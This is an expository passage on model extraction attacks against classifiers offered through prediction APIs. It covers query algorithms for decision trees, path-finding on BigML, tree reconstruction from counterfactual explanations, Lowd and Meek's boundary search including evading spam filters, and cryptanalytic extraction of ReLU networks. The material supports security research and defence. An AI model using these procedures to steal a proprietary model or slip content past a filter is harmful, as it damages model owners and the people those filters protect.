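Each new term is correct. When the learner stops changing the input, the input is at some approving leaf. If the input still differed from b on a feature not tested on the path to that leaf, the learner could have changed that feature and kept the label positive, so it would already have done so. The remaining differences are therefore exactly the conditions on the path that b fails, so each approving leaf can supply at most one term for each b.

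The terms also ensure that every new b reaches a new rejecting leaf. If an earlier b had reached the same leaf, its DNF would already reject the input, so the input couldn't be a counterexample that the hypothesis wrongly approves. With p approving and q rejecting leaves, the method needs at most

$$pq + q + 1$$

equivalence queries and $pq \cdot n(n+1)/2$ membership queries. The second bound is larger than for monotone DNF because one pass over the features may not be enough. In a general tree, a feature that mattered at first may stop mattering after others have changed.

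For a tree with 30 features and 32 leaves, half of them approving, this comes to 273 equivalence queries and 119,040 membership queries, regardless of the tree's depth. For the tree with 30 conditions in a row, 61 equivalence queries are enough. If an attacker replaces the equivalence queries with random tests and allows an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the 32-leaf tree takes at most about 354,000 API calls.

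Feldman and Shoham describe Bshouty's method as polynomial in n and in the sizes of the target's smallest DNF and CNF (an AND of ORs). A tree with s leaves can be written as a DNF with at most s terms and as a CNF with at most s clauses. Some rule systems with no small tree can be learned in a similar way. In *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions*, Bshouty (2025) considers targets that combine the outputs of d monotone DNFs in any way, such as "flag the payment if one set of rules applies, unless a second set does". With two sets of ten terms each, the bound is 121 equivalence queries and, for 30 features, 108,900 membership queries. Both bounds grow exponentially with the number of rule sets.

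Bshouty's tree learner outputs an AND of ORs of ANDs, which *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) calls a depth-3 formula. For the 32-leaf tree, the formula can contain 256 terms. A thief who wants to resell predictions can use it as it is, since a computer evaluates it almost instantly. But the formula doesn't show which feature the tree tests first, or which short list of facts led to a particular rejection.

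### Attackers who cannot choose the inputs

Some attackers have only a log of ordinary inputs and their labels. There are about $10^{71}$ ways to draw a 32-leaf tree over 30 features, so by the earlier bound for a reused pool, about 16,800 random examples contain enough information for a copy with 1% error. As with monotone DNF, the hard part is computing that copy from the examples.

The fastest known general method (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) takes time $n^{O(\log s)}$ for trees with s leaves. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that an improvement would also give much better algorithms for finding the valid codeword closest to a corrupted message, a well-studied problem about error-correcting codes. It also shows that, under the standard assumption that the complexity classes W[1] and FPT differ, no polynomial-time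 method can output a tree even slightly more accurate than guessing.

This left open whether an attacker could learn efficiently by outputting some other kind of function instead of a tree. Servedio's 2025 survey still listed the question as unsolved. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that the attacker cannot, assuming that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of telling slightly wrong linear equations in secret numbers from random ones, and much of modern encryption depends on its difficulty. If LWE takes close to exponential time, no method can learn trees with up to n leaves over n features in time $n^{o(\log n/(\log\log n)^2)}$. This lower bound nearly matches Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's running time of $n^{O(\log n)}$. A weaker form of the assumption is enough to rule out polynomial time.

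Together with Bshouty's algorithm, this shows how much a thief gains from choosing inputs. An attacker can learn these trees in polynomial time through an open API, while learning them from only a log is hard. But Vardi's result concerns the worst distribution of inputs and very large n, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular lender's tree is safe from someone with 16,800 real applications. Similarly, Koch and colleagues note that popular methods such as XGBoost work well in practice by combining many small trees that each correlate slightly with the data, although finding even one such tree is hard in the worst case.

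### Finding a readable tree

A thief might want a tree in order to study the owner's policy, or to pass the copy off as an in-house model. Legitimate model builders have the same problem when they convert an accurate but opaque classifier into a tree to explain it. In their 2023 paper, Koch and colleagues prove that if the target has a tree of size s, finding a tree of size s that agrees with it on all but a small constant fraction of inputs is NP-hard, even when the learner has membership queries as well as random examples. The fraction is measured under the distribution that supplies the examples.

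The proof uses graphs. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one, even approximately, is NP-hard. Given a graph, Koch and colleagues define a function with one feature per vertex. It is positive only when exactly two features are 1 and an edge joins their vertices.

When every feature is 0, a tree for this function follows a path whose tested vertices must form a vertex cover. If the path tested neither end of some edge, the input for that edge would reach the same leaf as the all-zero input, although their labels differ. Testing A is enough if the graph's edges are A–B, A–C and A–D, but the path has to test at least two vertices if the edges are A–B and C–D. A learner that always found the smallest tree would therefore provide information about the smallest vertex cover.

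Two further steps turn this into a theorem about learning. Most of the tree checks that all the other features are 0, so the small difference that the vertex cover makes to the tree's size can be hard to detect. Koch and colleagues modify the function by adding extra copies of the features, which makes this difference dominate. They then identify a small set of inputs such that any tree that is accurate on them must be large, which rules out a small tree that is only approximately right.

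Membership queries don't help because anyone who can see the graph can answer them without knowing its smallest vertex cover. The problem stays hard even if the learner receives a complete description of the target, including a larger decision tree that computes it. So a thief with a perfect working copy can still face an NP-hard problem in reducing it to a small, readable tree.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if the learner may return a tree larger than necessary by a constant factor, however large. The earlier proof, which reduces from vertex cover, couldn't easily show hardness even for a factor of 2, because a simple algorithm finds a vertex cover at most twice the smallest size.

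The new proof amplifies a small gap by combining r separate copies of a hard function into one function, which is positive when an odd number of the copies are positive. A tree for the combined function can run the trees for the copies one after another, so its size is the product of their sizes. The main difficulty is proving that no tree can save much by handling the copies together. If no tree can, an unavoidable excess of 1% for one copy becomes a factor of 2 for 70 copies.

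These results leave room for algorithms that return much larger trees. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method is one, and the size of its tree can be of order $n^{\log s}$. For $n = 30$ features and $s = 32$ leaves, this is $30^5$, or about 24 million, which is too large for a person to read. In 2023 Koch and colleagues conjectured that no query algorithm can substantially improve on the method's running time if it must output a tree.

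A real target may still be easy to learn. If it uses only ten known features, the attacker can query all 1,024 combinations of their values and then find the smallest tree by working through $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ cases, each of which fixes some features and leaves the rest free. If all the inputs matching a case have the same label, one leaf is enough. Otherwise the attacker tries each free feature as the next test, adds the sizes of the best trees for its two values, and keeps the smallest total. With 30 features there would be about 206 trillion cases.

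The difficulty also depends on the distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues cite a 2022 query algorithm by Blanc, Lange and co-workers that finds trees in almost polynomial time, $\mathrm{poly}(n) \cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$, when accuracy is measured on uniformly random inputs. All these hardness results assume that the thief sees only the tree's labels. If an API also reports which leaf each input reached, the thief can copy the owner's tree without searching for a small one.

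## Decision trees on a commercial service: leaf identifiers and counterfactual explanations

In 2016, the machine learning service BigML let users train decision trees and charge others for predictions. Its API returned a confidence value with every label. Tramèr and colleagues used these values to extract whole trees with a method called *path-finding*. To their knowledge, this was the first practical example of exact decision tree learning.

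BigML's trees were more general than Boolean trees because they could also compare a numeric feature with a threshold or test a categorical feature, which takes one of a fixed set of values.

### Confidence values as leaf identifiers

All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence value. BigML calculated the confidence from the training examples at the leaf and reported it to five decimal places. Since leaves usually differ in the number or mix of their examples, the label and confidence together usually identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues call an interface that returns such an identifier a *leaf-identity oracle*.

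A leaf identifier can be far more useful to an attacker than a label. The tree described earlier approves only applicants who meet all 30 of its conditions. With labels alone, the attacker sees the same rejection for nearly every input and may need over a billion queries. But each condition has its own rejecting leaf, so when the attacker corrects the condition that caused a rejection, the identifier changes even if the applicant now fails a later condition. The attacker can therefore work through the conditions one by one.

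### Finding every path

In path-finding, the attacker starts with a random input and records which leaf it reaches. The attacker then varies one feature at a time to find which values keep the input in that leaf. Whenever a change leads to a new leaf, the attacker saves the changed input and later repeats the process from there.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that tests Size, a number from 0 to 100, and Color. The first input, which is red with Size 50, reaches leaf 2. Setting Size to 0 leads to leaf 1, and setting it to 100 leads to leaf 5. Binary search then finds the thresholds, 40 and 60, with about 17 queries each at a precision of 0.001.

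The attacker next tries the other colours with Size 50 and finds three more leaves. Leaf 2 therefore contains exactly the red inputs with Size above 40 and at most 60. The attacker now has five new inputs to explore, two from changing Size and three from changing Color.

The binary search relies on every leaf having its own identifier. Then, if two sizes give the same identifier, every size between them does too, as with the decision lists whose rules all return different labels.

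To prove that path-finding reaches every leaf, suppose it stops after missing some. Among all pairs of a visited leaf and a missed leaf, choose a pair whose paths from the root separate at the deepest node. When the attacker explored the visited leaf, it varied the feature tested at that node and so found a leaf on the other side. That leaf's path separates from the missed leaf's path at a deeper node, which contradicts the choice of pair. The proof assumes that identifiers are unique and that no interval is narrower than the search precision.

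For a Boolean tree with m leaves and d features, the attacker tries d changes at each leaf, which takes O(m·d) queries. If the attacker keeps all the answers, md + 1 queries are enough. The tree with 30 conditions has 31 leaves and takes at most 931 queries. The method based on labels alone needs a number of queries polynomial in d and $2^{\text{depth}}$. For a long, thin tree like this one, that number is exponential in the number of leaves.

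The result is a list of leaves with the range of values that leads to each. The attacker can turn this list into a tree by finding a test that doesn't cut through any leaf's range, splitting the list there, and repeating. The rebuilt tree may lack some details of the original. If one path tests whether Size is above 20 and later whether it is above 40, only the second threshold affects the leaf's range. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which steals trees by inducing hardware faults, lists this loss of repeated tests among the limitations of existing attacks.

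### Eight public trees and a live attack

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight public trees from BigML and simulated the API on their own computers. The table gives the number of queries and the share of test predictions that each copy matched. The last two trees predict numbers instead of classes.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete inputs only | Incomplete inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
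| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 queries, 100% | 29,609 queries, 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 queries, 92.45% | 4,013 queries, 100% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 queries, 99.98% | 2,752 queries, 100% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 queries, 99.13% | 4,081 queries, 99.81% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 queries, 87.20% | 21,808 queries, 99.70% |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 queries, 100% | 1,150 queries, 100% |
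| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 queries, 100% | 1,788 queries, 100% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 queries, 100% | 7,390 queries, 100% |

Path-finding exactly recovered all three trees whose leaves had unique identifiers. When neighbouring leaves share an identifier, the search can miss the split between them and any branches beyond it.

This happened with the Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked. Its data set has only 430 records, about two per leaf, so it isn't surprising that many leaves had the same confidence value. With complete inputs, the attack used few queries only because it never visited most of the tree.

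The Email Spam copy matched 87.20% of predictions on test emails but 100.00% on uniformly random inputs. Its errors were in parts of the tree that real emails often reach but random inputs almost never do, so an attacker who tested the copy only on random inputs would have missed them.

Incomplete inputs allow a faster attack that starts from the root. If an input lacks the feature that a node tests, BigML's API can stop at that node and return its prediction and confidence. An empty input therefore stops at the root. The attacker then fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature tested at the root leads to a different node. BigML's responses also listed the features on the path, including the missing one, so the attacker didn't have to try them all. After finding the root's threshold or categories, the attacker repeats the process in each branch.

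This reduced the number of queries for every tree except Steak Survey, which the attack now recovered in full. The attack also handled repeated identifiers much better, probably because it could detect a split from the feature list even when the leaves below had the same identifier.

For a live test, Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on German loan data, offered it on BigML as a black box, and attacked it from another account. They obtained the number of features and their types and ranges from BigML's public gallery. They ran one version of the attack with complete inputs and another with incomplete inputs. Both recovered the tree's paths exactly, although two of its 26 leaves shared an identifier. The first version took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes, and the second took 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes, with most of the time spent waiting for answers. A customer who expected to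 need more than 1,150 predictions could save money by stealing the tree.

Removing the confidence values would stop this attack on classification trees. Rounding them to three or four decimal places severely weakened it on most of these trees, but IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance remained just as easy to extract until the values were rounded to two. Rounding confidence didn't protect the two trees that predict numbers, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

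Tramèr and colleagues didn't test extraction of trees from labels alone. *TrEEStealer* (2026), which steals trees through hardware side channels, notes that few researchers have studied query attacks on trees. It reports that the later attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues relaxes the assumptions of path-finding and is slightly more accurate, but needs even more queries.

### What BigML returns in 2026

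The 2026 version of BigML's manual, *Classification and Regression with the BigML Dashboard*, describes most of the features that path-finding uses. Each individual prediction from a classification tree comes with a confidence value or probability. Users can leave fields blank, and under one setting the service then returns the prediction and confidence of an internal node. Batch predictions leave out confidence by default, but users can add it.

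BigML also explains individual predictions, which may give an attacker more information. An explanation shows how much each field contributed and sometimes gives a range of values. In the manual's example, the explanation attributes part of the prediction for a 44.93-year-old person to an age between 30.5 and 45.47. BigML calculates these explanations from the path through the tree, so an attacker could learn two thresholds without a binary search. According to BigML's release notes, the API returns explanations on request.

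The manual describes these functions for people using their own models, who can also download the whole tree. The functions help a thief only if the owner keeps the tree private and customers receive the same information with their predictions.

### Counterfactual explanations as queries

Another common kind of explanation is the *counterfactual explanation*, an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. For example, it might show a rejected applicant that the lender would have approved the same application with a slightly higher income. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, cite the EU's data protection law as one reason to explain automated decisions.

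The nearest counterfactual is more useful to an attacker than a label but more limited than an equivalence query. In effect, the attacker proposes that every input has the same label as the one submitted and receives the nearest counterexample, but it can't propose any other hypothesis this way. Mansouri and colleagues show that one counterfactual query is enough to learn a target that is positive on a single string, as was shown earlier for one equivalence query.

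Mansouri and colleagues also show that two queries identify a target that is positive inside a box, however many numeric features there are. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, the attacker first submits the input with every feature at 0. Unless that input is inside the box, the nearest positive point is the box's lower corner. Submitting the input with every feature at 1 gives the upper corner in the same way. With labels alone, the attacker has to search for each side of the box and can only approximate it.

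Counterfactuals don't help with every class. If the label depends on whether an even or odd number of relevant features equal 1, changing any one of those features reverses the label. The service can always return a counterfactual that changes the same feature, so the attacker learns nothing from it about the others. With 30 features, the attacker needs 30 queries using labels alone and at least 29 with counterfactuals.

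Counterfactuals also help little with the hidden-conjunction decision lists described earlier, because the nearest one changes only the first or second feature. If the attacker could hold those two features fixed, the nearest counterfactual would be the hidden string itself. A service might offer this option to avoid suggesting changes that a customer can't make, such as a loan applicant becoming younger.

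### Reconstructing a tree from counterfactuals

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume the attacker can restrict counterfactuals to any chosen region. The service must return the nearest input in that region with a different label, or report that none exists. The attacker can then simulate an equivalence query for a tree by submitting one input for each leaf of its proposed tree and asking for a counterfactual within that leaf's region. If every leaf's label is correct and no leaf's region contains a counterfactual, the whole tree is correct.

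Their Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) builds the tree as follows:

1. Choose an unexplored region, starting with the whole input space, and submit its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual within the region.
3. If there is one, split the region where the counterfactual differs from the centre, and explore the resulting regions later.
4. If there is none, record the whole region as a leaf with the centre's label.

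In the paper's example, two numeric features range from 0 to 1. The nearest counterfactual to the centre, (0.5, 0.5), is (0.5, 0.4), so TRA splits the space where the second feature equals 0.4. In the upper part, the next counterfactual gives a threshold of 0.7 on the first feature. Each counterfactual lies on a boundary of the target, so it gives the threshold directly, whereas path-finding has to search for it.

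When no regions remain, the copy agrees with the target on every input. The attacker can also stop early, because TRA gives each new region a provisional label. Earlier attacks based on counterfactuals didn't guarantee an exact copy. Aïvodji and colleagues, for example, trained a copy on the submitted inputs and their counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals only added training examples near the boundaries.

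### Comparing the attacker with someone who knows the tree

Some trees need many queries because they have many regions. *Competitive analysis* accounts for this by comparing the attacker's query count with that of someone who already knows the target and only has to prove that the copy is correct. Computer scientists also use it for a robot exploring an unknown building, comparing the robot's route with the best route for someone who has the map.

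Let $Q_A(f)$ be the number of queries that attack A uses on target f, and $Q_{\text{opt}}(f)$ the fewest that would do if f were known. The attack is *c-competitive* if, for every target,

$$Q_A(f) \leq c \cdot Q_{\text{opt}}(f).$$

There are 16 functions that each label exactly one 4-bit string positive. A learner that sees only labels may need 15 queries to identify the function, but someone who already knows the string can confirm it with one. No deterministic method can therefore be better than 15-competitive. With 30-bit strings, the ratio is over a billion.

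For a tree with n different thresholds, Khouna and colleagues show that even someone who knows the tree needs at least 2n + 1 counterfactual queries. For a tree with a single long branch, these are n queries to locate the thresholds and n + 1 to confirm the leaves. TRA can need more because it may find the thresholds in an unhelpful order.

Suppose a lender scores income and debt from 0 to 100. It refers anyone with a debt score above 60 to staff, approves everyone else whose income score is above 55, and rejects the rest. TRA first queries an applicant with both scores at 50, who is rejected. The nearest different outcome is at an income score of 55, so TRA splits there. The debt threshold runs through both halves, so TRA must find it twice. Each half takes three queries, one to find the threshold and two to confirm the regions on either side of it, which makes seven in total with the first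 query. Someone who knew the tree would split on debt first and need only five, so the ratio is 7/5.

The ratio can become much larger. If the tree has $s_i$ thresholds on feature i, drawing every threshold across the whole space produces a grid with $\prod_i(s_i+1)$ cells. In the worst case, TRA has to confirm every cell separately. Khouna and colleagues' formula for its competitive ratio simplifies to

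$$\frac{2\prod_i(s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

With three thresholds on each of ten features, TRA may need 2,097,151 queries when 61 would be enough for someone who knew the tree. Submitting a different point in each region wouldn't help. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better ratio if it only splits regions at the counterfactuals it receives.

Their experiments went much better than this worst case. They trained trees on public data sets, including loan and census records, and computed the nearest counterfactuals themselves. TRA usually recovered the trees exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, although the difference was smaller for large trees on data with over 40 features. The two attacks use different interfaces, so the comparison also reflects how much more information a counterfactual can give than a leaf identifier.

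TRA also works on random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Path-finding doesn't, because a forest's output doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree. Khouna and colleagues recovered forests of 100 trees, with 6,855 nodes on average, using about 130 counterfactual queries, although Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that such ensembles would be harder to extract. Forests of five trees, with 487 nodes on average, took about 74 queries.

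These forests used criminal defendants' records that had only five features, three binary and two integer. Much of a large forest can be redundant on such a small input space, so these results don't show how many queries an attack on a forest with dozens of features would need.

TRA also depends on the service finding the nearest counterfactual every time. If the service misses one, TRA may record a region with several labels as a single leaf. Many explanation tools use approximate searches that could make this mistake. Khouna and colleagues used an exact optimisation solver, but such solvers can be too slow for interactive use. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) presents a faster exact method for tree ensembles, which would make it more practical for a service to give the answers TRA needs.

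## Linear classifiers and ReLU networks

A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and gives a positive label if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, so the class contains infinitely many targets. A series of q two-class labels has at most $2^q$ possible values, so an attacker who receives q labels can tell at most $2^q$ targets apart. No finite number of labels is enough to identify every target exactly, so the attacker can only find the weights to some precision ε.

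Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the distance between weight vectors, which measures this precision once both vectors are scaled to length 1. The scaling is necessary because doubling all the weights and the threshold doesn't change any label.

### Searching for the boundary

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how a spammer could learn about a filter by sending it test messages. Their method for linear classifiers starts from one input with each label. Suppose a lender approves an applicant with income x and savings y when 5x + 2y > 25. The attacker knows that the lender approves (6, 4) and rejects (1, 2).

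1. The attacker looks for a feature that matters by changing the approved applicant's features, one at a time, to the rejected applicant's values. Here one change is enough, because the lender rejects (1, 4). Income must have a positive weight, and the attacker sets it to 1, since only the ratios between weights affect the labels.
2. Binary search between (1, 4) and (6, 4) closes in on the boundary at (3.4, 4). Thirteen queries locate it to within 0.001.
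3. Subtracting 1 from the income score gives (2.4, 4), an applicant who is exactly 1 income point short of approval.
4. The attacker raises this applicant's savings score by 1, then 2, then 4, until the lender approves. Another binary search finds that an increase of 2.5 is just enough. Since 2.5 points of savings make up for 1 point of income, the weight of savings is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

The boundary point gives the threshold, 3.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5. The copy approves when x + 0.4y > 5, which is the lender's rule divided by 5.

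With more features, the attacker repeats the last step for each one, lowering the value if raising it has no effect. A feature with weight zero never changes the label, so the attacker needs to know when to stop searching. Lowd and Meek assume a limit on how much the nonzero weights can differ in size, which bounds how far the attacker must search. If no change within that bound affects the label, the attacker sets the weight to zero.

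Each binary search takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries, so d features take on the order of d log(1/ε). Each additional decimal digit of precision requires about 3.3 more queries per feature. No method can do much better, because d weights with k binary digits each contain about dk bits of information and a label carries at most one bit. Learning from random examples, by contrast, takes on the order of d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors.

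A stored weight has only finitely many digits, so an attacker who knows how many can recover it exactly. Lowd and Meek show that if the classifier's description has length s, a precision of $2^{-2s}$ is enough to determine the weights exactly. The number of queries is then polynomial in d and s.

A spammer may be able to get past a filter without learning the whole classifier. Lowd and Meek assign a cost to every change to a message, since some changes make the message less effective at selling. If the costs add up across features, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The spammer estimates the weights, picks that feature, and uses one more binary search to find how far to change it.

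The method fails when features can only be 0 or 1, because there are no values in between to search. Suppose a filter adds weights of 3, 5 and 11 for three words and 0.5 for a fourth, and blocks messages that score above 8. The fourth word changes the result only in a message that contains the first two words but not the third, because the other words must score exactly 8. If the threshold were 10, no combination of the other words would score exactly 10, so the fourth word would never matter. With many words, deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek still give an efficient method that gets a message past such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

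### Confidence values and labels compared

Confidence values make the search unnecessary, because each one from a logistic regression gives a linear equation in the weights. For a probability p, the equation is

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with the score x + 0.4y − 5. The confidence for (0, 0) is 0.00669, which converts to a score of −5. The confidences for (1, 0) and (0, 1) convert to −4 and −4.6. Subtracting the first score from the other two gives weights of 1 and 0.4. Three queries therefore recover the whole model, including the scale of the weights, which labels don't determine.

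When Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on two-class models, it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one billionth. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how much training data the owner used.

By default, Amazon's service divided each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight, so Tramèr and colleagues first had to find the edges of the bins. They did this by searching for the points where the confidence value changed, and then solved for the weights. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

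With labels alone, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average on the same kind of two-class model, or 50 times as many. Tramèr and colleagues also tried *adaptive retraining*, in which the attacker trains a copy on random queries, asks for the labels of inputs near the copy's own boundary, retrains, and repeats. This took 827 queries on average to match more than 99% of the labels tested. Lowd and Meek's method was more efficient once the attacker had enough queries for a line search on every feature. But it doesn't work if the service itself converts categories into 0-or-1 features, whereas adaptive retraining was about as accurate with that conversion as without it.

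Chandrasekaran and colleagues later used newer query algorithms to extract most linear classifiers from labels alone with about 900 queries, or 9 cents' worth of Amazon predictions. Leaving out confidence values therefore raises the cost of stealing a linear model, but the cost is still very low.

### Counterfactuals for linear models

A single counterfactual explanation can reveal as much as all these queries. If the service uses Euclidean distance, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary, so the step to it from the input is perpendicular to the boundary and parallel to the weight vector. For the applicant (0, 0), the lender's service would return (4.31, 1.72). The ratio 1.72/4.31 gives the relative weight of savings, 0.4, and because the point lies on the boundary, it also gives the threshold.

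Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual query is enough to recover a linear classifier's decision boundary for any distance given by a differentiable norm. The attacker also needs one label to know which side of the boundary is positive.

Other distances reveal less. If the service adds up the absolute changes in the features, the nearest counterfactual to (0, 0) is (5, 0). This gives one point on the boundary and shows that income matters at least as much as savings, but not how much more. The attacker needs d independent points on the boundary, and badly chosen inputs can produce the same point twice. For example, (1, 0) also leads to (5, 0). Otto and colleagues use the first query to learn the direction in which the service moves inputs, then choose d more inputs that guarantee enough independent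 points.

They also study *robust counterfactuals*, which lie far enough beyond the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision again. An attacker who knows the safety margin can work back from the counterfactual to the boundary, but needs each input's label to know which direction to go. Asking for the labels doubles the number of queries.

| What the service returns | Queries for d features | Precision |
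|---|---|---|
| Label only | on the order of d log(1/ε) | ε |
| Exact confidence value | d + 1 | exact |
| Nearest counterfactual, differentiable distance | 1 | exact |
| Nearest counterfactual, other distances | d + 1 | exact |
| Robust counterfactual, differentiable distance | 1, plus 1 label | exact |
| Robust counterfactual, other distances | d + 1, plus d + 1 labels | exact |

These results assume that features can take any real value, that the attacker knows which distance the service uses, and that the service always finds the nearest counterfactual. The nearest counterfactual is easy to find when the model is linear.

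Otto and colleagues also consider an attacker who has a log of labelled inputs but can't send well-chosen queries. The attacker can use linear programming to check whether all linear classifiers that fit the log agree on a new input. If they do, the attacker knows the input's label without querying the model.

### Infinite classes where choosing inputs helps

The d log(1/ε) bound depends on the attacker being able to query any point, including points that no customer would submit. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares this attacker with one who can choose only from a pool of sampled inputs. For linear classifiers with two features, it proves that the unrestricted attacker needs on the order of ln(1/ε) labels whatever the distribution of inputs. The attacker with a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case.

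The hard case for an attacker who can query only the pool is a set of n inputs on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the target may label only one input in the pool positive, and finding that input can take about n queries. Outside the circle, the positive side of the line covers a much larger area, so an attacker who can query there finds it more easily. Wang and Dughmi's proof uses the fact that if a linear classifier gives several points the same label, it gives that label to every point between them. A constant number of well-chosen queries can therefore settle the labels of a constant fraction of the remaining inputs. For more than two features, they cite a 2020 result by Hopkins and co-workers that also gives a nearly optimal logarithmic bound.

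Choosing the inputs doesn't help with every infinite class. If the target is positive on an interval of unknown position and length, the interval may be so short that the attacker has to search the whole domain for it, which takes on the order of 1/ε queries. This is the continuous version of the class with one positive string.

Wang and Dughmi also construct a class of functions with four linear pieces. Given a candidate function, two well-chosen queries are enough to check its labels on any finite set of inputs. But finding the target without a candidate still takes a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε. They prove that fast learning is possible if a constant number of queries can always halve the set of possible labelings, and they conjecture that this condition is also necessary.

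### Reading weights from kinks

A neural network with one hidden layer applies several linear functions to the input, passes each result through a nonlinear function, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Each linear function, together with the nonlinear function applied to its result, is called a *neuron*. In a ReLU network, the nonlinear function outputs the larger of 0 and its input.

Tramèr and colleagues copied small networks by fitting a second network to the confidence values. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that matched 99.96% of test labels. But the equations are no longer linear, and the fitting procedure can stop at a solution that doesn't match the target. When queries returned only labels, about 108,200 queries per network gave 99.16% agreement on average.

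ReLU networks allow a more precise attack, because they are *piecewise linear*. Each neuron is either off, contributing nothing, or on, contributing a linear function of its input. The network's output is therefore linear except at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. Consider

$$f(x,y) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + y - 4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3y + 5).$$

At (2, 0) the first neuron is about to switch on, because its input is exactly 0. The attacker can find such a point by moving along a line and using binary search to locate a change in slope. It then takes a small step of 0.1 in opposite directions and calculates how far the output departs from a straight line:

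$$f(2.1, 0) + f(1.9, 0) - 2f(2, 0) = 0.6.$$

The second neuron is on at all three points, so its contribution is linear and cancels out. The same calculation in the y direction gives 0.3. The first neuron's two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1, as they are in the formula. To check whether they have the same sign, the attacker steps in both directions at once. The result is 0.9, the sum of the other two, so the signs are the same; opposite signs would have given 0.3.

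An attacker who finds the kink still doesn't know on which side of it the neuron is active. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), negating a neuron's weights and constant leaves the kink in the same place and changes the output only by a linear function. Researchers call this unknown the neuron's *sign*, and the attacker has to determine it in a separate step.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and treat the second layer as if it were the first. But it can't set the second layer's inputs freely, because ReLU outputs are never negative and many are 0. A kink in the second layer reveals only the weights from first-layer neurons whose outputs are nonzero at that point, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several kinks.

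Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into a practical attack. They compared it to recovering a cipher's key from chosen inputs, and noted that nobody designs neural networks to resist such attacks. They extracted a handwritten-digit classifier with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 neurons in less than an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

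The attack requires the network's raw numerical output, computed with 64-bit precision. The attacker must take very small steps around a kink, because a larger step might cross a kink from another neuron. If the service rounded its answers to a few decimal places, the small differences that reveal the weights could disappear. Carlini and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and neurons in each) and can submit any input. They considered only the network's use of ReLU essential to the attack, but work published in 2026 has extended this kind of extraction to other activation functions.

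### Which networks an attacker can provably recover

No method can recover every ReLU network with a fixed number of queries, even from exact outputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves this with a network of three neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+r) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-r).$$

This function is 0 except for a spike of width 2r around c. If the attacker has queried finitely many points and received 0 every time, a narrow enough spike can still fit between them. The paper therefore gives a weaker guarantee for random queries: with high probability, any network that agrees with the target on the queries agrees with it on all but a small fraction of inputs.

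The spike depends on three neurons cancelling each other exactly. With two or more features and generic weights (weights without exact coincidences), they can't cancel this way, because no two neurons in a single hidden layer have parallel boundaries. Each neuron then causes a kink along an entire line or plane, and a random line through the input space will cross it. Daniely and Granot (2023, cited in Shen, Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers a functionally equivalent copy of a one-hidden-layer network without knowing its width. Their proof uses a similar condition on the weights.

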